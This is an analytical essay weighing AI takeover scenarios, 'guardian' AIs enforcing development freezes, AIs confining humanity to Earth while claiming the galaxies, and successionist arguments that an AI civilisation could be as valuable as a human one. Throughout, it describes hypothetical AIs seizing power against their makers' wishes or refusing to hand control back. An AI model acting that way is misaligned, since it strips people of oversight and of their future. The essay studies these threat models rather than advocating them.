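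Barnett replies that mainstream theories of consciousness suggest that AIs could well be conscious. Functionalism holds that a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. He also expects economic pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, which matter morally on some versions of utilitarianism. But even if machines can be conscious, the most efficient ones may not be. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* raises the possibility that only a tiny subset of useful information processing involves consciousness. Someone who thinks the AI's civilisation has a 50% chance of being conscious, and would otherwise match ours, should set a at 0.5, which still makes the pause well worth it.

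Conscious AIs might still pursue something worthless. A reader of Barnett's essay objected that Yudkowsky had already explained why advanced AI would probably have such goals. Another cited Nate Soares's view that a takeover would most likely fill our part of the universe with tiny, pointless structures, leaving little or no conscious experience. Barnett answers that human data and training will shape the AIs people actually build, and that nobody has good evidence about what those AIs will value. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a random mind, but it is less convincing about an AI that has taken power against its makers' wishes, because its training has already failed in at least one important way.

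The freeze itself is further evidence about *a*. AI Frontiers describes a compromise by Carl Shulman and Bostrom in which AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium, though 0.01% of the reachable galaxies would be about two million galaxies. An AI with the rest of the universe would give up very little by letting people have that much. If it keeps them on Earth anyway, either it considers them dangerous or it cares very little about what they want. The second would be a reason to expect a low *a*, since an AI indifferent to eight billion people may be just as indifferent to the minds it creates.

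Those minds might also suffer. One of Barnett's readers feared that an AI would split into countless copies as it spread, each trained by reinforcement and possibly able to feel pain. Distant copies would take so long to exchange signals that their values would drift apart, so even a kind original could not keep its copies kind. In that case a could be negative, and the further the AI spread, the worse the outcome.

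Even complete knowledge of the AI's civilisation would not settle the value of a, because moral theories disagree about what to count. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of critical-level theories, on which adding a happy life is good only if it is above a certain standard. If the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create huge numbers of barely happy minds, a total utilitarian might consider that civilisation ideal and make a positive, while a critical-level theorist would consider it worse than nothing and make a negative.

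### Values that are ours

Several of Barnett's readers rejected the impartial standard. They argued that people have to judge the future by some set of values, and the only ones they have are their own. An AI will probably not share those values, they said, so the future it builds will probably be worse by human standards. Barnett asked whose standards these were, since humans disagree with one another. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds.

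The best answer came from a reader who said that values differ by degrees. Children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, so one generation can expect the next to care about many of the same things. The reader added that people have inherited obligations to those before and after them, and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's related idea that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Someone who loves singing, friendship and jokes has a reason to want them to continue, and an equal amount of unfamiliar pleasure in another galaxy does not replace them.

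Barnett doubts that most people care so much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the second, everyone suffers two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the second involves extreme suffering, so their choice would show only that they care about other things besides the species. A fairer test would offer the same 100 good years in both cases and let people choose whether humans or aliens succeed them.

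*Alignment and succession* raises a harder problem for Barnett's critics. If everyone is allowed to pursue their desires without justifying them, then the researchers are allowed to build a powerful AI because they want to, and the AI is allowed to take over for the same reason. This is a good objection to the claim that all desires are equally valid. But people can believe their values give them strong reasons to resist a takeover without believing that the AI's values give it a right to succeed.

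*Eigenism* (2026) offers a more systematic alternative, in which a being's wellbeing matters more the more closely that being is connected to one's own community. On this view, copying the same mind a trillion times adds relatively little, and AIs should not have much autonomy until society has integrated them. For an AI that had cut itself off from people, *a* would be close to zero.

This also weakens the astronomical-waste argument. Humans living in a distant galaxy a billion years from now would have very little connection to anyone alive today. One of the readers who defended obligations to descendants accepted that these obligations are much weaker towards very distant generations. If closeness is what matters, the AI's civilisation and most of the human future both matter less, and there is less reason to treat permanent loss as tens of millions of times worse than delay. Barnett is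 right that people can't count distant humans impartially and then refuse to count AIs merely because they aren't human.

### When nobody knows what a is

Barnett's final defence is that AIs might produce more or less value than humans, and he thinks that without evidence either way people should suspend judgement. He warns against committing to a pause on a "knife's edge", such as a 51% chance that delay is better.

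When a is uncertain, its expected value is 1 only if the chance that the AIs would do better than people balances the risk that they would do worse. If there is a 90% chance that the AI's civilisation matches ours and a 10% chance that it is worthless, for example, the expected value is 0.9, and the century-long pause in the table is still slightly worthwhile.

Suppose the two nearly balance, with a 51% chance that the AI's civilisation is worthless and a 49% chance that it is twice as good as ours, so that the expected value of a is 0.98. Cutting the takeover risk from 20% to 5% then gains 0.3% of the future, while a century-long pause loses about 1% to background risk. Barnett is right to reject the pause in this case. But if a 20-year pause achieved the same cut, it would lose only 0.2% and be slightly better than no pause.

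A pause might also help people find out what a is. One of Barnett's readers suggested delaying any replacement of humanity until researchers could study the goals of AI systems properly. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, choosing without knowing which yields 1 on average, whoever ends up in control. If people learned the answer first and handed over control only if a was 2, the average would be 1.5. That gain is about fifty times the loss from a century's pause.

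The gain depends on people being willing to hand over control. Barnett replied that delay would mainly make AI serve human interests, which could entrench human control even if AIs would do more good. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people would follow moral advice they disliked. If people would never give up control, the pause would yield no more than 1, even if they learned that a was 2.

People who remain in charge can still create happy digital minds, or even choose AI successors, so many of the best AI futures are open to them, but after a takeover they can't reject the worst ones. This is the main weakness in treating the good and bad possibilities as symmetrical. They would be symmetrical only if people were very unlikely to choose those good futures themselves, and Barnett and Bentham's Bulldog have some grounds for thinking so.

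### Why release may come too late

If the AI had left the galaxies alone, people who escaped after ten million years could still have 99.8% of the future, provided they survived. Here the AI has been using that time. Let s be the share of the reachable universe still available when custody ends. The future is then worth

**s + (1 − s)a**

so release adds only s(1 − a). If a is 0.5 and people regain 1% of the resources, their freedom adds half of one per cent to the total. If a is 1, it adds nothing on the impersonal view, however much it means to the people concerned.

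The release formula gives a rough estimate of s. Let u be the fraction of unclaimed resources that the AI claims each year. Leaving other dangers aside, the expected share still available is

**λ/(λ + u + d)**

If the AI claims 1% of the unclaimed universe each year, people are left with half of the universe when custody lasts a century on average, and about one part in 100,000 when it lasts ten million years on average.

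The AI can claim a galaxy long before its ships arrive, because people who set out later at the same speed would get there second. After ten million years, ships travelling at 90% of the speed of light would have reached less than one part in a billion of the accessible volume, but ships could already be on their way to the rest. If people had ships that travelled at 99% of the speed of light, they would overtake the AI's about 100 million light years out, ignoring the expansion of space, and could still reach most of the galaxies first. But a population that had gone ten million years without science would be unlikely to have the faster ships.

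People also couldn't simply take the nearer galaxies back. The AI might have used up their energy or turned their stars into machinery. If its civilisation contained conscious beings, people would be asking them to give up their homes. The higher a is, the stronger their claim to stay would be.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that under a stable world dictatorship where a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its "potential" but lose most of its expected value. Under this AI, even a successful revolution might recover very little.

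People could try to secure a share in advance. In the discussion of *Why I am not a successionist*, one participant proposed reserving everything within a billion light years for ordinary human life and leaving more distant space to those who want to maximise value impartially. People would get about one part in 4,500 of the reachable universe by volume, or roughly four million galaxies. Another participant objected that most people wouldn't risk everything they care about for somebody else's small chance of utopia. People would also need a way to enforce the agreement against an AI that controlled the other 99.98%.

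## How much of the difference comes from revisability

The seven freezes differ in who enforces them, how long they last, how dangerous the wait is and who can end it. The table compares them on the impersonal view. It uses an annual background risk of 1 in 10,000 when people enforce the freeze and 1 in a million when an AI does, and a 70% chance that the guardian AI hands over control. These inputs are illustrative. As before, the retained shares leave out the danger of the technology itself.

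| Case | Enforcer | Length | Who can end it | Retained share | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Governments or companies | 90 days | Whoever imposed it | 99.998% | People use the time to make AI safer |
| Treaty ban | Governments | 50 years | Member states, acting together | 99.5% | Background risk stays low |
| Very long halt | Governments | 10,000 years | Everyone, by agreement | 37% | The yearly risk during the wait |
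| Ban that is never lifted | Governments | Unlimited | Governments, but they never do | 0% | The release rate really is zero |
| Guardian AI | AI | 200 years | Only the AI | 70% | The chance of a handover |
| Frozen Earth, empty galaxies | AI | Permanent | Nobody | Practically 0% | Value is proportional to the number of lives |
| Frozen Earth, AI civilisation | AI | Permanent | Nobody | 50%, if the AI's civilisation is half as good as a good human one | The worth of the AI's civilisation |

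People's power to end a freeze guarantees very little about how much of the future it preserves. They could lift the 10,000-year halt or the endless ban in any year, but both preserve less of the future than the guardian's freeze, which they cannot revise.

The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from revisability. The treaty ban keeps 99.5% of the future and the frozen Earth with empty galaxies keeps almost none, but the two cases also differ in who enforces them, how long they last and how dangerous they are, not only in who can end them. Separating these causes requires changing one feature at a time.

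### Two enforcers, with and without release

Suppose a freeze either has a 1% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts a century on average, or never ends. Suppose also that an AI enforcing a freeze that can end has a 70% chance of following the plan. A human freeze that can end then keeps 0.01/0.0101 of the future, or 99%. An AI freeze that can end keeps 0.7 × 0.01/0.010001, or 70%.

| | With release | Without release |
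|---|---|---|
| Human enforcer | 99% | 0% |
| AI enforcer | 70% | 0% |

The retained share is 99 percentage points higher under a human freeze with release than under a permanent AI freeze. Adding release to the permanent AI freeze raises the retained share from 0 to 70%, which closes 71% of the gap. Then replacing the AI with people closes the other 29%.

If the same changes are made in the opposite order, replacing the AI with people adds nothing, because a ban that people never lift loses the future just as an AI's permanent freeze does. Adding release then raises the share from 0 to 99%, so release closes the entire gap. Averaged over the two orders, release closes about 85% of the gap.

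The order in which the features are added changes the answer because each feature's value depends on the other. A reliable enforcer is useful only if the freeze can end, and an end date is less useful if the enforcer may ignore it. An end date alone adds 70 points, a human enforcer alone adds nothing, and together they add 99. The extra 29 points require both changes, so there is no good reason to attribute them to only one.

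This problem is common in economics. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) points out that such breakdowns often depend on the order of the changes when inputs combine in a non-linear way. It recommends averaging over the possible orders, using a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. The parts then add up to the whole, but only because the method splits the 29 points equally. It is more accurate to say that release accounts for 71% to 100% of the gap, with 85% as a convenient midpoint.

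Other inputs give quite different results.

| Change to the basic inputs | Human freeze with release | AI freeze with release | Share of gap due to release, if added first | Share due to release, if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 70% | 71% | 100% | 85% |
| 98% chance of handover | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 30% chance of handover | 99% | 30% | 30% | 100% | 65% |
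| Human background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year | 91% | 70% | 77% | 100% | 88% |
| Human background risk of 1 in 100 a year | 50% | 70% | 140% | 100% | 120% |
| Average length of 10,000 years | 50% | 69% | 139% | 100% | 119% |
| "Permanent" freezes break down once in 10 million years | 99% | 73% | 71% | 110% | 90% |

A share above 100% means that switching from AI to human enforcement makes things worse. If the world under a human freeze is very dangerous, or the freeze lasts very long, the AI's protection outweighs the risk that it never gives up control. Release then has to make up for the loss of that protection as well as close the gap. In the last row, people protected by the AI have a 9% chance of outlasting its control, but only a 0.1% chance of outlasting their own endless ban.

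The enforcer accounts for some of the gap in the basic case only because the AI might break its promise. If "release" meant that the freeze actually ended, the AI's version would keep 99.99% of the future, slightly more than the human version. If release were added first, it would then account for 101% of the gap, and the enforcer for minus 1%. On the impersonal view, it hardly matters who enforces a freeze, except for how likely they are to end it and how safe they keep people until then.

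### Ending at all and choosing when

A revisable freeze lets people choose when to end it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that resuming development on a fixed date would be safe, and that waiting longer would rescue half of the cases where it wouldn't be. People who have to resume on that date keep 80% of the future on average. If they can discover that the date is unsafe and wait, they keep 90%. If the freeze never ends, they keep none of it, so 80 of the 90 percentage points come from ending the freeze at all, and the other 10 come from being able to choose when.

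Release accounts for 85% of the original gap. If we divide that share in the same proportion, about 76% of the original gap comes from the freeze ending and only 9% from people's ability to choose the date.

Revisability also accounts for the 76% if the freeze would not end without it. A treaty with no expiry date ends only if governments repeal it or it collapses. If it ends because governments can repeal it, revisability accounts for the whole 85%. An AI with a reliable timer would end its freeze anyway, so the power to change the date would add only the 9%.

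Economists have long made a similar distinction. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. Claude Henry published related work on irreversible investment the same year. In the standard example, a landowner can develop land now or decide later. Development is irreversible, and the owner doesn't yet know how valuable the land would be in its natural state.

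Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the value of learning before the later decision as

**E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])**

where B₀ is the later benefit of leaving the land alone, B₁ is the later benefit of developing it, and E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first part is what the owner can expect after finding out the truth and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect from choosing the option that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

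The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it is not. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest for good is worth 190 on average. An owner who waits to find out gets 320 or 140, for an average of 230. The extra 40 is the quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before deciding.

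People should prefer a revisable freeze to a permanent one, since they can always choose to keep the revisable freeze in place. A permanent freeze is like a landowner's promise never to clear a forest. Waiting is at least as good as making that promise, because an owner who waits can still preserve the forest later.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the quasi-option value from the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything. In the example with the fixed date, the simple option value is the 80 points from being able to resume development at all, and the quasi-option value is the 10 points from learning first. Fisher writes that postponing a decision has value only if the owner learns by waiting, but he compares the informed owner with one who can also develop later. Traeger measures the sum of his two values against an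 owner who must develop now or never, which is closer to the choice between a temporary and a permanent freeze.

### When the power to choose helps

Learning that a date is unsafe is useful only if people can do something about it. If they discover that the technology would destroy them and that no amount of research can make it safe, they must choose between a catastrophe and an endless freeze. On the impersonal view, both are worth almost nothing. The discovery would save everyone alive at the time, but it would hardly change the value of the long-run future.

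A later fixed date may be almost as good as a revisable one if extra time helps whether or not people know what is wrong. Suppose a second century of research would make half of the unsafe cases safe. At a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, waiting through that century in every case would keep 89.1% of the future remaining after the first, while waiting only when necessary would keep 89.9%. Being able to choose adds less than one percentage point because an unnecessary century of waiting loses so little. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the figures are 81% and 89%, so choosing matters much more.

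The full 10 points therefore come from revisability only if people have to identify a problem before they can fix it. That may be true of AI safety, where researchers often need a failed test to know what to work on. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, makes the general point that delay can be better than acting now only if people will be better informed when they decide later or the action will have become more beneficial. It also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which fits a treaty that any one of 190 countries could keep in force.

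Bostrom compared launch plans that respond to safety tests with plans that do not, and found that the tests increased expected utility by only a small percentage. He attributes this partly to his assumptions that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Results from studies of real environmental decisions vary more widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rica's forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the forests' ordinary value right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that giving up the chance to learn for another year offset more than 75% of what people would pay on average. So choosing when to act is not always worth only a ninth of the total.

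Being able to revise a freeze can also do harm. The economists' option values are never negative because the economists assume that decision-makers use information well. Governments might keep extending a freeze because each extension is easier than a launch. In the example, a revisable freeze keeps 90% of the future and a fixed one keeps 80%. The fixed freeze would be better if people had more than an 11% chance of extending the revisable one forever. A fixed end date protects against endless delay, but it would force people to resume in the 20% of cases where that is unsafe.

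The OECD also notes that climate policy can involve two kinds of irreversible mistake, because governments can't recover money spent on controls or undo the warming that happens while they wait. Technology policy has a similar problem, since people may be unable to undo either the launch of a dangerous superintelligence or the decision to let an AI enforce a freeze. A ban that people enforce themselves avoids both mistakes for as long as they keep control of it.

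People may also change their minds about what they want from the future. In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity one wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal but was badly flawed. He therefore sees great option value in preserving people's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. An AI that enforced a permanent freeze exactly as people had asked would be like the genie, because it would hold them to a decision they made before they understood it.

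### When the loss happens

If a freeze is so bad because it is permanent, it is unclear how to describe one that will probably, but not certainly, be permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe requires a permanent loss of potential. It would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it as they have to avoid existential catastrophes. But if humanity later escaped, the loss would not have been permanent.

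Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In their example, a regime's takeover is one catastrophe, and the loss of people's remaining hope of escape is a second. If people escape instead, the expected value of the future rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

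On this definition, revisability matters from the first day of a freeze. When a guardian with a 70% chance of handing over power takes control, the expected value of the future falls by about 30%. If it refuses to hand over power, the remaining 70% is lost too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't specify how large a loss has to be to count as a catastrophe, so the initial 30% loss might or might not qualify.

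The definition is harder to apply to a ban that slowly becomes permanent. In the earlier example, the ban's yearly chance of being lifted keeps shrinking, so it begins with a 37% chance of never ending. If the ban is still in place after a century, that chance has risen to 69%. Much of the future's expected value has been lost by then, but no single event destroyed it. A law that slowly becomes harder to repeal could therefore do as much damage as a coup and be much easier to overlook.

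In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves suggests, without claiming a watertight argument, that definitions based on lost potential and on lost expected value are equivalent in theory once "potential" is properly understood. A future that people are allowed to choose but almost certainly never will would then add very little to humanity's potential.

### People now alive

Whether a freeze lasts a century or forever makes little difference to most people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, so nearly all of them would die before the century ended.

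A freeze that lasts a century on average might end much sooner. If it has a 1% chance of ending each year, about 29% of people now alive would outlive it. If development then went well and they could expect another 1,400 years, the average remaining life across everyone now alive would be roughly 430 years, compared with 40 under a permanent human ban. The chance of an early end therefore matters a great deal to people now alive, but on the impersonal view, lifting a century-long ban after 20 years saves only about 0.8% of the future.

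Existing people might also benefit more from a good enforcer than from release. If an AI kept them at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they would live for about 1,400 years on average, even if its freeze never ended. Replacing that AI with a human government that might lift the freeze would cut their life expectancy by nearly 1,000 years. A person who cared only about living longer would choose permanent AI custody. But if the AI also froze medicine at today's level, they would have only 40 years left on average, and release would again be very valuable to them.

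### If a permanent freeze keeps some value

The two-by-two calculation treats a permanent freeze as worth nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues against assuming that futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, partly because different groups might divide up the future's resources. If a permanent freeze keeps some value, lifting the freeze would recover less.

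If value grows with the logarithm of future lives, a safe frozen Earth keeps 46% of the future's value. If, for simplicity, this holds under either enforcer, an AI freeze with a 70% chance of release keeps 84%. The chance of release adds 38 percentage points under an AI and 53 under people, for an average of about 45, compared with 85 in the basic case. It still closes roughly the same share of the gap between a permanent freeze and the full value, but that gap is only about half as large.

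A valuable AI civilisation changes the comparison more. If it is half as good as a good human one, a permanent AI freeze keeps 50% of the value. Suppose also that the AI claims 1% of the unclaimed universe each year, so that people can expect to recover half of it when a century-long freeze ends. A 70% chance of release then raises the total to only 67.5%, a gain of 17.5 points, compared with 70 points when the AI leaves the galaxies unclaimed.

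How much of the 49-point gap release closes depends on the order of the changes. If we add release first, it closes 36% of the gap. If we replace the AI with people first, half of the future's value disappears, because nobody settles the galaxies under an endless human ban. Adding release then restores 99 points, or about 202% of the gap. The average is 119%, but it is misleading because the two results are so far apart.

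### Self-government

None of these calculations count self-government as valuable in itself. Ord acknowledges that his method of adding up value ignores parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. But many people would object to AI custody even if it were safe, comfortable and certain to end.

Suppose an AI is certain to release people eventually, after a century on average. This preserves 99.99% of the future, while a human freeze of the same length preserves 99.01%. Someone who prefers the human freeze gives up about 1% of everything humanity could achieve in return for a century of self-government. On the impersonal view, that loss is as bad as delaying expansion by 50 million years. Many people would still choose the human freeze, though some probably don't believe any AI would be certain to release people.

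We could include self-government in the total, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about. But if each year of self-government has a fixed value, or each free life is somewhat better than an unfree one, including it barely changes the result. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, and the people on a frozen Earth are a tiny fraction of those who might live among the stars. Self-government can affect the comparison only if it is worth vastly more than other good things, or if people have a claim to it that larger benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh.

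I think the second possibility is more convincing.

Governments don't usually add up the benefits of letting adults vote before deciding whether to allow it. A person under a wise guardian can still object that nobody had the right to take the decision away, and that objection doesn't depend on how many people might live in other galaxies.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, offers another reason to care. Adams describes humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge and a more just society. He thinks the shape of human history matters beyond the total quality of the lives in it, much as the shape of a person's life does. On this view, a permanent freeze would end much of the project even if everyone remained happy. A century under a guardian would interrupt it, but people could later resume it as their own. The view also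 gives a reason to regret a takeover by AIs whose civilisation was as good as ours, because people would no longer be continuing what they had started.

However, a human enforcer doesn't guarantee self-government. Under MIRI's second treaty draft, the United States and China could keep a ban in place against the wishes of every other country. Someone in Kenya or Brazil would have no vote on when it ended, and might see little difference between that ban and one enforced by a machine. Future generations would also inherit a ban they had not chosen, although they might at least be able to repeal it.

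People can also keep self-government and still lose the future. If every generation freely votes to renew a ban until humanity dies out, each one keeps its right to decide, but the retained share is zero. If a guardian rules for 200 years and then reliably hands over power, people lose self-government for several generations but keep almost all of the future. Someone who cares about both has to decide how much of one to risk for the other, and the retained share measures only the loss of the future.
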